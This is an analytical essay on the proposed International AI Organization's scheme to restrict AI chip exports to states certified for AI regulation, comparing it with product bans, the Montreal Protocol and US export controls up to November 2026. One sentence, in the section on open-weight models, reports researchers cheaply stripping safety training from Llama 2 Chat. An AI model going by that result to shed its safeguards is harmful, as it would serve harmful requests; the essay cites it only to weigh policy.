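# Making access to AI chips conditional on certified AI regulation

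## How would certification govern access to chips?

AI chips are high-end data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Only a few firms can make them, so the governments with authority over those firms can cut off other countries' supply. Under one proposal, chip-exporting states would sell only to states that an international body had certified as meeting an agreed minimum standard of AI regulation.

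*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certification scheme run by an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO does not exist, and the restriction on chips is an optional part of the proposal. "Civilian" covers all AI except what states build under their own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The paper concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. It puts civilian AI first mainly because private firms build most of the leading models and arms control tends to be slow.

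They argue for an international standard partly because a model that one country regulates badly can do damage in another, since people can reach it online and thieves can copy it like any other file. Another reason is that a government with strict rules may lose business to countries with laxer ones, which tempts every government to loosen its rules.

The IAIO would certify states through jurisdictional certification, a finding that a state has written the international standard into its law and can reliably enforce it. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies. An international inspectorate with access to the leading companies' training methods could leak those methods, and the countries that host the companies would be reluctant to let it in. Domestic regulators can also react faster when a firm breaks the rules, and each state keeps some freedom over how it meets the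 standard. The drawback is that the IAIO would have to judge a regulator's work without seeing most of what the regulator sees.

Certification would be modeled on three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization audit how well states oversee airlines and shipping, and other states can keep out planes or ships from a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force assesses states' rules against money laundering and publicly lists those whose rules are weak.

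### From standard to export licence

The IAIO would first work with national regulators and firms to write standards for what a state's rules for AI developers and data centres must contain. Auditors would then review the state's statutes and whether it can enforce them. They would probably have to check results as well as texts. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which scores countries against 11 practical outcomes. A state that passes the audit would get the certificate. A state too small or too poor to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but the state would still have to impose any penalties itself.

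Member states would enforce certification through their trade laws, because the IAIO itself could not punish anyone. Under a product ban, members would refuse to import goods or services whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state. Under an input restriction, they would refuse to export chips or other inputs needed to make AI to an uncertified state.

Trager and colleagues put the product ban first in their design and add export controls as a way to give the standards "further weight". Their list of the regime's elements marks the certificate requirement for chip exports as optional, but not the basic import standard. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that a commitment to ban imports "would be" one of the standards for certification and that a commitment to ban exports of inputs "could be" another.

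If a cloud company in an uncertified state orders 5,000 chips from a seller in a member state, the seller must apply to its own government for an export licence. Officials refuse because the buyer's country has no certificate, regardless of the buyer's reputation. If the country does have one, the application must still pass any other tests the exporting government applies. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues say that certification would likely be "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for these exports, because existing restrictions already appear to depend on additional factors. The United States, for example, had been restricting chip sales to China since October 2022. A certificate would therefore only entitle a country to be considered for exports. This is a serious weakness for any state whose rivals control the chips, since it might meet every requirement of the standard and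 still receive no chips.

A refusal also achieves little if the buyer can go to another supplier. To prevent this, the design borrows from the multilateral export control regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. *The multilateral export control regimes* (Brockmann and Héau) describes the four as informal groups of states that agree on guidelines, while each member writes its own law and issues its own licences. Members tell one another which exports worry them and how they are deciding, and a "no undercut" policy keeps a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. If the same policy applied to chips, the cloud company in the example would get the same answer in every member state.

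These regimes also have long experience with goods that, like AI chips, are mostly harmless, such as common chemicals and laboratory equipment. They often withhold technology for geopolitical reasons, whereas certification would base refusal on an IAIO standard that any state could in principle meet. The IAIO might be as informal as the existing regimes, however, which would be a weakness because a member that ignores a guideline may lose little beyond the goodwill of the others.

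### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

A state that refuses a chip sale loses money, while every country shares any gain in safety. Each exporter would therefore prefer that the others refuse. This free-rider problem is a common reason why states fail to punish breaches of international agreements.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions part of the standard. After some lead time, a state would have to write them into law to get or keep its certificate. A member that kept licensing chip sales to uncertified buyers would no longer meet the standard and would lose its certificate. Other members' laws would then shut out its AI products and cut off its supplies. A state that depends on the other members would therefore lose more than it gained from such sales. Enforcement would be the default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change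 the rules.

The paper says that this reverses the usual logic "to some extent", and the qualification is needed because somebody at the IAIO still has to find the breach and withdraw the certificate. A large exporter may doubt that anyone would dare, so part of the political problem moves from the trade ministries to the certifying body.

Founding members would also need more political will to accept such a clause than to accept a request that they restrict trade. Trager and colleagues think leaders could partly offset this by honestly presenting the stricter agreement to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem. The researchers worry more about departures. If a key state left, others could follow, and the agreement could revert to its weaker form, without the clause, or collapse. Losing a few key markets might be enough to cause this.

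Trager and colleagues do not explain how the cascade would unfold, but the clause suggests a sequence. If a large member left, the remaining members would have to stop trading chips and AI products with it. Some would value that trade above the certificate and leave too, and each departure would make the certificate worth less to those who stayed. Although the rule holds small members in place, it would thus make a large member's exit much harder for the system to survive. Trager and colleagues respond that this type of requirement has worked well elsewhere, including in some aspects of maritime regulation.

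They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as evidence that trade links make agreements effective. Hoffman's team searched some 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to be pooled, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted the results to Z-statistics, which measure how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty.

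Poirier and Hoffman, who co-wrote the study, later summarised its findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit. Within those five fields, the team compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement (which includes financial sanctions and expulsion), and found that only enforcement was associated with better results.

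Trager and colleagues conclude from this that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance law are the most likely to succeed. This conflates two findings. Mathieu Poirier explained in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. An AI safety agreement would not be an ordinary trade treaty, since its aim would be regulation and the loss of trade would be the penalty, so the finding about the other five fields is more relevant. That finding supports having some penalty, but does not show that a trade penalty works better than the alternatives. It is also a correlation, and governments that agree to penalties may be the ones that already intended to comply.

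The study also found no benefit from oversight without enforcement, which counts against relying on audits alone. Maritime treaties were among those with disappointing results, and one of the IAIO's three models comes from that field. Smaller negotiating groups did better, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. This fits Trager and colleagues' suggestion that a few major players might start the regime and let the trade penalties draw in the rest.

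### Compute inside the standard

A certified state would also have to regulate compute, meaning the computing power behind AI systems and the hardware that supplies it. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which a developer would need a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴. The developer would file its training plans in advance, including the data and hardware, and the regulator could check that the run took place on that hardware.

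Firms that train with more than a certain amount of compute would need their own licence. To get one, they would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have obeyed the rules in the past. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would also need a licence. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they buy, protect the models they hold, report customers who train frontier models, and deny compute to unlicensed firms and projects.

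The duty to turn away unlicensed customers matters for the input restriction because a firm in an uncertified state that cannot buy chips might otherwise rent them over the internet from a data centre in a certified one. The duty would prevent this as long as members do not license firms from uncertified states, but Trager and colleagues leave open whether members could license such firms.

The two numerical thresholds fit each other fairly well. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip when the proposal appeared, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. For 1,000 chips the time to reach the model threshold is

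10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A data centre at the licensing limit for data centres could therefore train a model at the licensing limit for models in about a month. A centre with 900 chips would need no licence and could train the same model in 32 days. An operator could also spread its chips over several sites and link them. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might count total computing speed instead of chips, and consider how close together the clusters are and how fast their connections are.

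Both thresholds now look very small. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, the largest known training run was for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the suggested threshold, and the 1,000 H100s above would need about 40 years to complete it. The largest data centre Epoch knows of has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and, at the same 40%, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in an hour. The suggested threshold was low even in 2023, since Epoch places the original GPT-4 above 10²⁵ FLOP. For 2027, Epoch projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP in a conservative scenario and about 80 in an aggressive one.

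Trager and colleagues offered the 10²⁴ threshold only as an example and expected regulators to adjust it, which is awkward because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which argues for a lower threshold. But ordinary training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them and makes licensing more expensive for every certified state to run, which argues for a higher one.

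The IAIO could also track where AI chips are and who owns them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps track nuclear material. Trager and colleagues treat this as another optional part and recommend exploring an ownership registry that gives each piece of hardware a unique ID. Auditors could compare a state's list of licensed data centres with the chips known to be in the country. A registry might also expose resale if a chip sold to a buyer in a certified state later turned up in an uncertified one.

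### When would a state seek a certificate?

The pull of the input restriction depends on how much a certificate improves a state's chances of getting chips. An inequality makes this easier to see. It is this reference's own simplification and does not come from Trager and colleagues. A state seeks certification if

V × (p_c − p_u) > C

where V is the value of the chips to the state, p_c the chance of getting them with a certificate, p_u the chance of getting them without one, and C the cost of complying with the standard, in the same units as V.

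The "no undercut" policy and the enforcement clause lower p_u by closing off other sellers, while smuggling and domestic chip production raise it. The IAIO lowers C by providing monitoring as a service. A footnote makes a certificate necessary but not sufficient for access to chips, which keeps p_c down, most of all for states that the exporters distrust. The inequality leaves out the product ban and the benefits to a country of good AI regulation itself, so a state might join even when the inequality implies that it would not.

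Suppose the chips are worth V = 100 to a state and joining costs it C = 20. If a certificate raises the chance of supply from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected gain is 80 and the state joins. If it raises the chance only from 0.4 to 0.5, the expected gain is 10 and the state stays out, although it values the chips just as much. Even if the chips were worth 200, the gain would be 20, which only equals the cost.

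## Why might withholding chips be stronger than banning products?

Several of Trager and colleagues' premises favour restricting inputs over banning products, though they never say which would hurt an uncertified state more. They expect a product ban to make certification very attractive if most large markets adopt it. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and describe the supply chains for AI chips as highly concentrated. If they are right, withholding a physical good made by a handful of firms should take fewer governments and less investigation than shutting out software and everything made with it. This ranking is an inference from their paper and later work on compute, and it holds only while the target has no good substitute for the chips.

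### Why hardware is easier to control than software

The main later work is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Robert Trager and Lennart Heim worked on both this paper and the IAIO proposal. The paper gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI.

Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that draw a great deal of power. One of their examples is a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs

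20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 25,500 kW, or 25.5 megawatts,

before cooling and networking. A site like that needs permits and a large grid connection. Its owner could still hide it underground or inside a factory, and a satellite image does not show what the chips are computing.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, for example, and failed.

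Chips are also quantifiable. Officials can count them and look up their speed and memory, so a rule can contain a number. Nobody can measure researchers' talent this way. The last property is the concentrated supply chain, which makes the other three more useful because a regulator has few sellers to watch.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate trained models "low" for detectability and quantifiability and "medium" for excludability. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they matter for the choice of penalty because enforcing a product ban means tracking trained models and whatever people make with them.

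### One chip and the governments that can stop it

The US company Nvidia designs and sells the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, using machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC then packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Almost all of that memory has come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

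Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most AI developers use, above 90%. Their figures are a few years old, but Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reports that Nvidia's lead is spreading from training models to running them. The exception is China, where Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

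| Step | Supplier | Share | Government that can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below (2020) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all between them | South Korea, United States |
| Design and sale | Nvidia | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs (2021–23); 34% of AI chips in China (first half of 2026) | United States |

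The GPU figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. That omission matters less for export control than for competition policy, because both are US companies subject to the same export controls. The US government can also restrict many sales by foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology.

Export refusals take effect at different speeds along the chip supply chain. If the United States blocks a shipment of finished chips, the buyer is affected within months, but if the Netherlands blocks a lithography machine, the buyer loses chips that a factory would have made years later. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and that refusal still limits which chips Chinese factories can make.

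### How the two penalties compare

A product ban closes markets, so its force depends on how much of the target's trade the members control. If they buy 60% of its AI exports, the target keeps the other 40% and can redirect some of what it loses. The "most large markets" that Trager and colleagues have in mind would have to include the United States and the European Union, and probably China. A single government can stop a chip sale at its own stage of the supply chain, as long as no rival supplier can take over that stage. Four governments could therefore provide most of the pressure, and China would not have to be one of them. But in so small a group, each member is indispensable. A product ban could still work after losing a medium-sized market, while a chip restriction would achieve little without the United States.

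Violations are also easier to trace with chips, at least up to the first sale, because chips are physical goods that cross borders with invoices. A customs officer inspecting car parts cannot tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country designed them with a language model, and software does not pass through customs at all. Trager and colleagues mention chain-of-custody audits, which the timber trade uses to follow certified wood from the forest to the shop, and technical marks that show where a digital file came from. These marks help sellers prove a product's origin, but sellers who want to hide it will leave them off. Importers would then have to demand proof from every seller, including firms in certified states.

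The product ban is also slightly harder to defend legally. Trager and colleagues think both measures are compatible with world trade rules on their face, because those rules have exceptions for safety and national security. But they note that the exceptions usually apply to a final product and only "arguably" to how it was made. A ban on ordinary goods because AI helped produce them would depend on the exceptions also covering how goods are made.

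A country under a product ban can sell elsewhere, conceal the AI, or use AI only at home. A government that wants AI mainly for its own hospitals, police or domestic industry would therefore lose little. Without chips, the same government could not build those systems at scale unless it found another supplier. A product ban would be stronger against a country that makes its own chips, because that country still wants foreign customers.

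### The ozone treaty tried both

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a useful test because its trade measures covered both the chemicals and the products. Under UNEP's text of *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. In UNEP's copy of the original 1987 version, the export ban applied only to developing-country members, but later amendments extended it to all members. The article also lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data. This comes close to jurisdictional certification because a state that follows the rules can get access without joining the treaty.

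The members drew up a list of products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and fire extinguishers. The list took effect in 1992, and members that had not objected then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members. A possible ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them was much more ambitious, because it might have covered anything from electronics to frozen food.

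The treaty's technical panel examined that idea in 1993. According to a 1997 OECD review, the panel found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, at high cost, but that electronics made using them as solvents retained no detectable traces. It concluded that testing would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. In *Decision V/17*, published by UNEP, the parties agreed that such a ban "is not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to keep the question under review.

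Most of what a ban on AI products would have to catch is made with AI but doesn't contain it, which can include spreadsheets, drugs and car parts. Governments might accept higher costs for AI than the ozone panel did if they thought the danger great enough, but spending more would not help them detect AI's use in a product that carries no trace of it.

The precedent is less favourable to the input restriction in another respect. According to the OECD, the mere possibility of product bans strongly signalled to exporters that they could not survive outside the treaty while using these chemicals. The threat later proved unworkable, but it may already have brought countries into the treaty. Many commentators credit the trade measures as a whole with persuading several countries to join, and the review calls South Korea perhaps the most important case. It also warns that their effect is hard to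 separate from that of other policies, such as the treaty's fund for developing countries, which set aside an extra $80 million for the accession of China and India. Negotiators also disagreed about the purpose of the trade measures. Duncan Brack's chapter on them found that some saw participation as the main aim, while others chiefly wanted to stop industry from moving to non-members.

Supporters of a chip restriction should also worry that substitutes could undermine it, even though they helped the ozone treaty. Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals arrived faster and more cheaply than anyone had expected, and a country that adopted them was advancing the treaty's goal. But a country that develops a substitute for an imported AI chip escapes the penalty without adopting any of the rules.

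### How a state could manage with fewer chips

Several factors lower V, the value of the chips in the joining condition. The most immediate is that chips already in a country keep working after the exporters cut it off. A Chinese news report on the IDC figures, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), put Nvidia's shipments to China at 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% on a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, and nearly 1.9 million in those two half-years alone. Their effect on V should fade as they fail or become outdated.

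Running a model also takes far less compute than training one. A single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, as Sastry and colleagues note, so a ministry or a criminal group could use one without a large data centre. Serving a whole population takes many more. In 2019, Amazon's cloud business put running models at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Nvidia estimated 80 to 90%. A state that wants AI throughout its economy therefore still needs many chips, even if it never trains a model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) reports that some leading supporters of US export controls now defend them by arguing that China will be able to build frontier models anyway, but that a shortage of chips limits how widely it can use them.

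Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained model, so others have much less need to train their own. Anyone who downloads one can also remove some of the safeguards that certification would require. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it answered most harmful requests. If certified states allow their companies to publish weights, uncertified states will benefit from chips they could not buy. The IAIO's standard could restrict publication, but many developers and governments would object.

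Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger R1 model. A developer with few chips can thus benefit from a training run that somebody else paid for.

Better algorithms have a less obvious effect on V. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by around 400% a year. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain each year, so a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need 2,000 next year and 400 the year after. Some valuable systems never needed much compute. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the licensing threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested.

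Whether this weakens the restriction depends on what the state wants. If it wants a fixed ability, such as translation or protein prediction, V falls every year. If it wants to keep up with the leaders, the better algorithms help it less, because the leaders have them too and have more chips to run them on. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep needing more compute for as long as larger training runs bring better results. For a state that competes at the frontier, efficiency could even raise V, because each chip does more. But the IAIO standard is mainly about danger, and a dangerous ability may well be a fixed one. A restriction could keep its influence over ambitious states while becoming less and less able to stop other states from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

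### Other sources of chips

Domestic production raises p_u, the chance of getting chips without a certificate, and China's production is far ahead of that of any other country that might stay outside the regime. 凤凰网 put Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 at 572,000 AI chips, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nine of the eleven Chinese manufacturers that IDC tracks shipped more than before. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

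These figures suggest that Chinese chips are a fast-growing but still incomplete substitute for Nvidia's. Nvidia's sales fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's growth made up roughly half of that. The comparison is rough because IDC counts chips rather than computing power and did not specify which Nvidia models it included. Nvidia still leads in frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). That gap may close, since analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the home market, according to *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware).

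Lithography is the harder part. Chinese factories have made advanced chips without EUV by passing the silicon through older machines several times, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the light but had not yet produced a working chip. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want researchers to estimate the "breakout time" that a country such as China or North Korea would need to make a chip comparable to the H100. The IAIO would need the same estimate to judge how long the threat of withholding chips would last.

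China's progress also matters for countries with no chip industry. If China stayed outside the IAIO and had chips to spare, it could sell them to any state without a certificate. One such supplier would be enough to remove the chokepoint and raise p_u for all of these states. Smuggling and rented compute also raise p_u, and neither requires building a chip factory.

### Retaliation, and the incentive to build around

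A target with a chokepoint of its own can retaliate. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of them, and that it would separately review uses in advanced chips. A month later, as part of a truce, China suspended the new rules, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

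That exchange is a problem for the input restriction. Retaliation does not make chips less useful to the target, but it gives exporters more to lose by refusing to sell, and if one of them gives way, p_u goes up. Few states have such leverage, so the restriction would press hardest on countries that cannot retaliate, and these seldom have the most advanced AI.

Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to get rid of it. When Chinese customers cannot rely on Nvidia, domestic chip companies have a better market and the Chinese government has more reason to subsidise them. Sastry and colleagues warn that denial could eventually produce a wholly separate supply chain. Ball calls an alternative ecosystem "inevitable", after which compute would no longer work as a tool of foreign policy. That is too strong as a general claim, since most countries could not build such an industry at any price,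 but a single country that succeeded and exported its chips would give the others an alternative.

Conditional access should provoke less investment in substitutes than a flat ban does. A state that can get chips by regulating AI has a cheaper option than building its own EUV machines, provided it believes the offer. But a certificate would not guarantee supply. A government that expects to be refused anyway will invest in substitutes however it regulates AI, and each substitute that works makes the certificate less valuable.

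The limits also compound. In the earlier example, V = 100, C = 20, and a certificate raises the chance of supply from 0.1 to 0.9, for an expected gain of 80. If domestic chips raise p_u from 0.1 to 0.5, the gain drops to 40. It also drops to 40 if open-weight models and better algorithms halve V instead. The state still joins in either case. If both happen, the gain is 50 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 20, which only equals the cost of complying.

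## What do US chip export controls since October 2022 show?

The chip export controls that the United States has built up since October 2022 are the nearest real test of an input restriction. One government writes most of these rules, based on whether a country is a rival and whether buyers there might pass chips on to one, not on how the country regulates AI. The controls therefore cannot show whether states would adopt AI rules to get chips. They do show how well a refusal keeps chips out (p_u in the joining condition) and how far a state that meets an exporter's terms can rely on supply (p_c).

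### The first rules and their reach into Taiwan

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), calls this a "chokepoint" strategy. BIS targeted four technologies in which the United States and its allies had a strong lead: chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and design software. A leading reason for the restrictions was China's use of AI for surveillance and to modernise its military.

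The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling otherwise similar chips to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

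990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The main limit is 4,800, with a lower limit for some other chips, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese factory would not normally need US permission to ship goods to China. But under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers a chip made abroad if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of US technology or software. Engineers design advanced chips with US software, and TSMC's production lines contain US machines, so shipping these chips from Taiwan to Shanghai requires a US licence even if they never enter the United States. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing the machines, parts and software it depends on.

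BIS has used this power more and more. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended US jurisdiction to more goods made abroad and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Gibson Dunn says BIS has arguably claimed more jurisdiction than it can enforce. Under an input restriction, the rule would let the United States enforce a refusal in Taiwan without waiting for Taiwan's government to pass a law, but the regime would lose this reach if the United States left.

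The United States still needed allies to restrict chipmaking machines. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands, which was already withholding ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, began to require licences for some of its older deep-ultraviolet ones. Both acted under US pressure, almost a year after the first US rule, and the delay gave Chinese chip factories time to stock up.

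### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the export control that came closest to making chip access conditional for most of the world. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and buyers there faced almost no limits. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS would refuse exports to them by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed that none of the middle countries had yet adopted similar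 controls on chips and computing power.

Buyers in the middle tier had four main ways to get chips. The amounts in the table come from Gibson Dunn and from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer in the middle tier | 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s |
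| Country allocation | Buyers with an ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
| National approval | Companies from any country outside the bottom tier, for one country at a time | About 320,000 advanced chips over two years |
| Universal approval | Companies from the top tier | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% outside the top tier in total |

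A government could double its country's allocation to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with the United States that aligned their export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy. This provision was the most like jurisdictional certification, because a government could get more chips by changing its own policy.

Companies that wanted one of the two approvals had to meet detailed security conditions. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists checks on owners, staff and suppliers, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data. Companies also had to prevent customers from the bottom tier from using their chips. BIS set the quotas for national approvals so that the resulting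 clusters would be about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The US conditions partly overlap with the data-centre licence that Trager and colleagues propose, but a country could have met all of them without testing any models or licensing any developers.

The rule also gave governments a fairly weak reason to act. Signing an arrangement let a country import 50,000 more chips, whereas one company with national approval could bring in 320,000 without its government signing anything. Chips imported under either type of company approval did not count against the country's allocation. An extra 50,000 H100s is a lot of computing power for a small country but very little for one that hopes to host the largest data centres, since the biggest that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000.

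Nobody knows how governments would have responded to the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and from US partners. Companies had been given until 15 May to comply. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally rescind the rule. In the meantime, it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

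### Reversals on China, and the rule of November 2026

US policy towards China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip, with a total processing performance of about 2,400, to stay under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

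In January 2026 BIS moved applications to sell China the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Within nine months of blocking one chip, the government was willing to consider sales of another with more than six times the processing power. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and several conditions, none of which concerned China's AI regulation. An independent US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, the buyer had to screen remote users, and sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

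Chinese companies could use advanced chips without owning them by renting them abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Operators already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

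"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Diffusion Rule provides a check on this division. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also equates the rule's country allocation, 790 million in total processing performance (TPP), with roughly 50,000 H100s, which is about 15,800 TPP per chip.

The US threshold is about a quarter below the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues would license a data centre. Theirs depends on the size of the site, while the US threshold counts the computing power available to restricted customers, so a very large data centre with one small Chinese client would stay below the US limit. BIS also adds together data centres that share work over a network, which addresses operators splitting their chips between sites to avoid a licence.

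At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 52 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The rule should therefore stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips abroad, if operators obey it. It will do less to stop them from running models. Copies of a model do not need to communicate with one another, so a company can serve its users from many small, unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

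The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with US headquarters are exempt if exporters file reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the US export system. This resembles the enforcement clause in Trager and colleagues' design, except that here one government both makes the rule and decides whether a country has broken it.

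### How many restricted chips reached China

The largest estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that these chips draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If they were all H100s, with eight to a 10.2-kilowatt server, that would be nearly 1.2 million chips. The true number is probably lower, because newer chips use more power each and the 1.5 gigawatts may include power for cooling.

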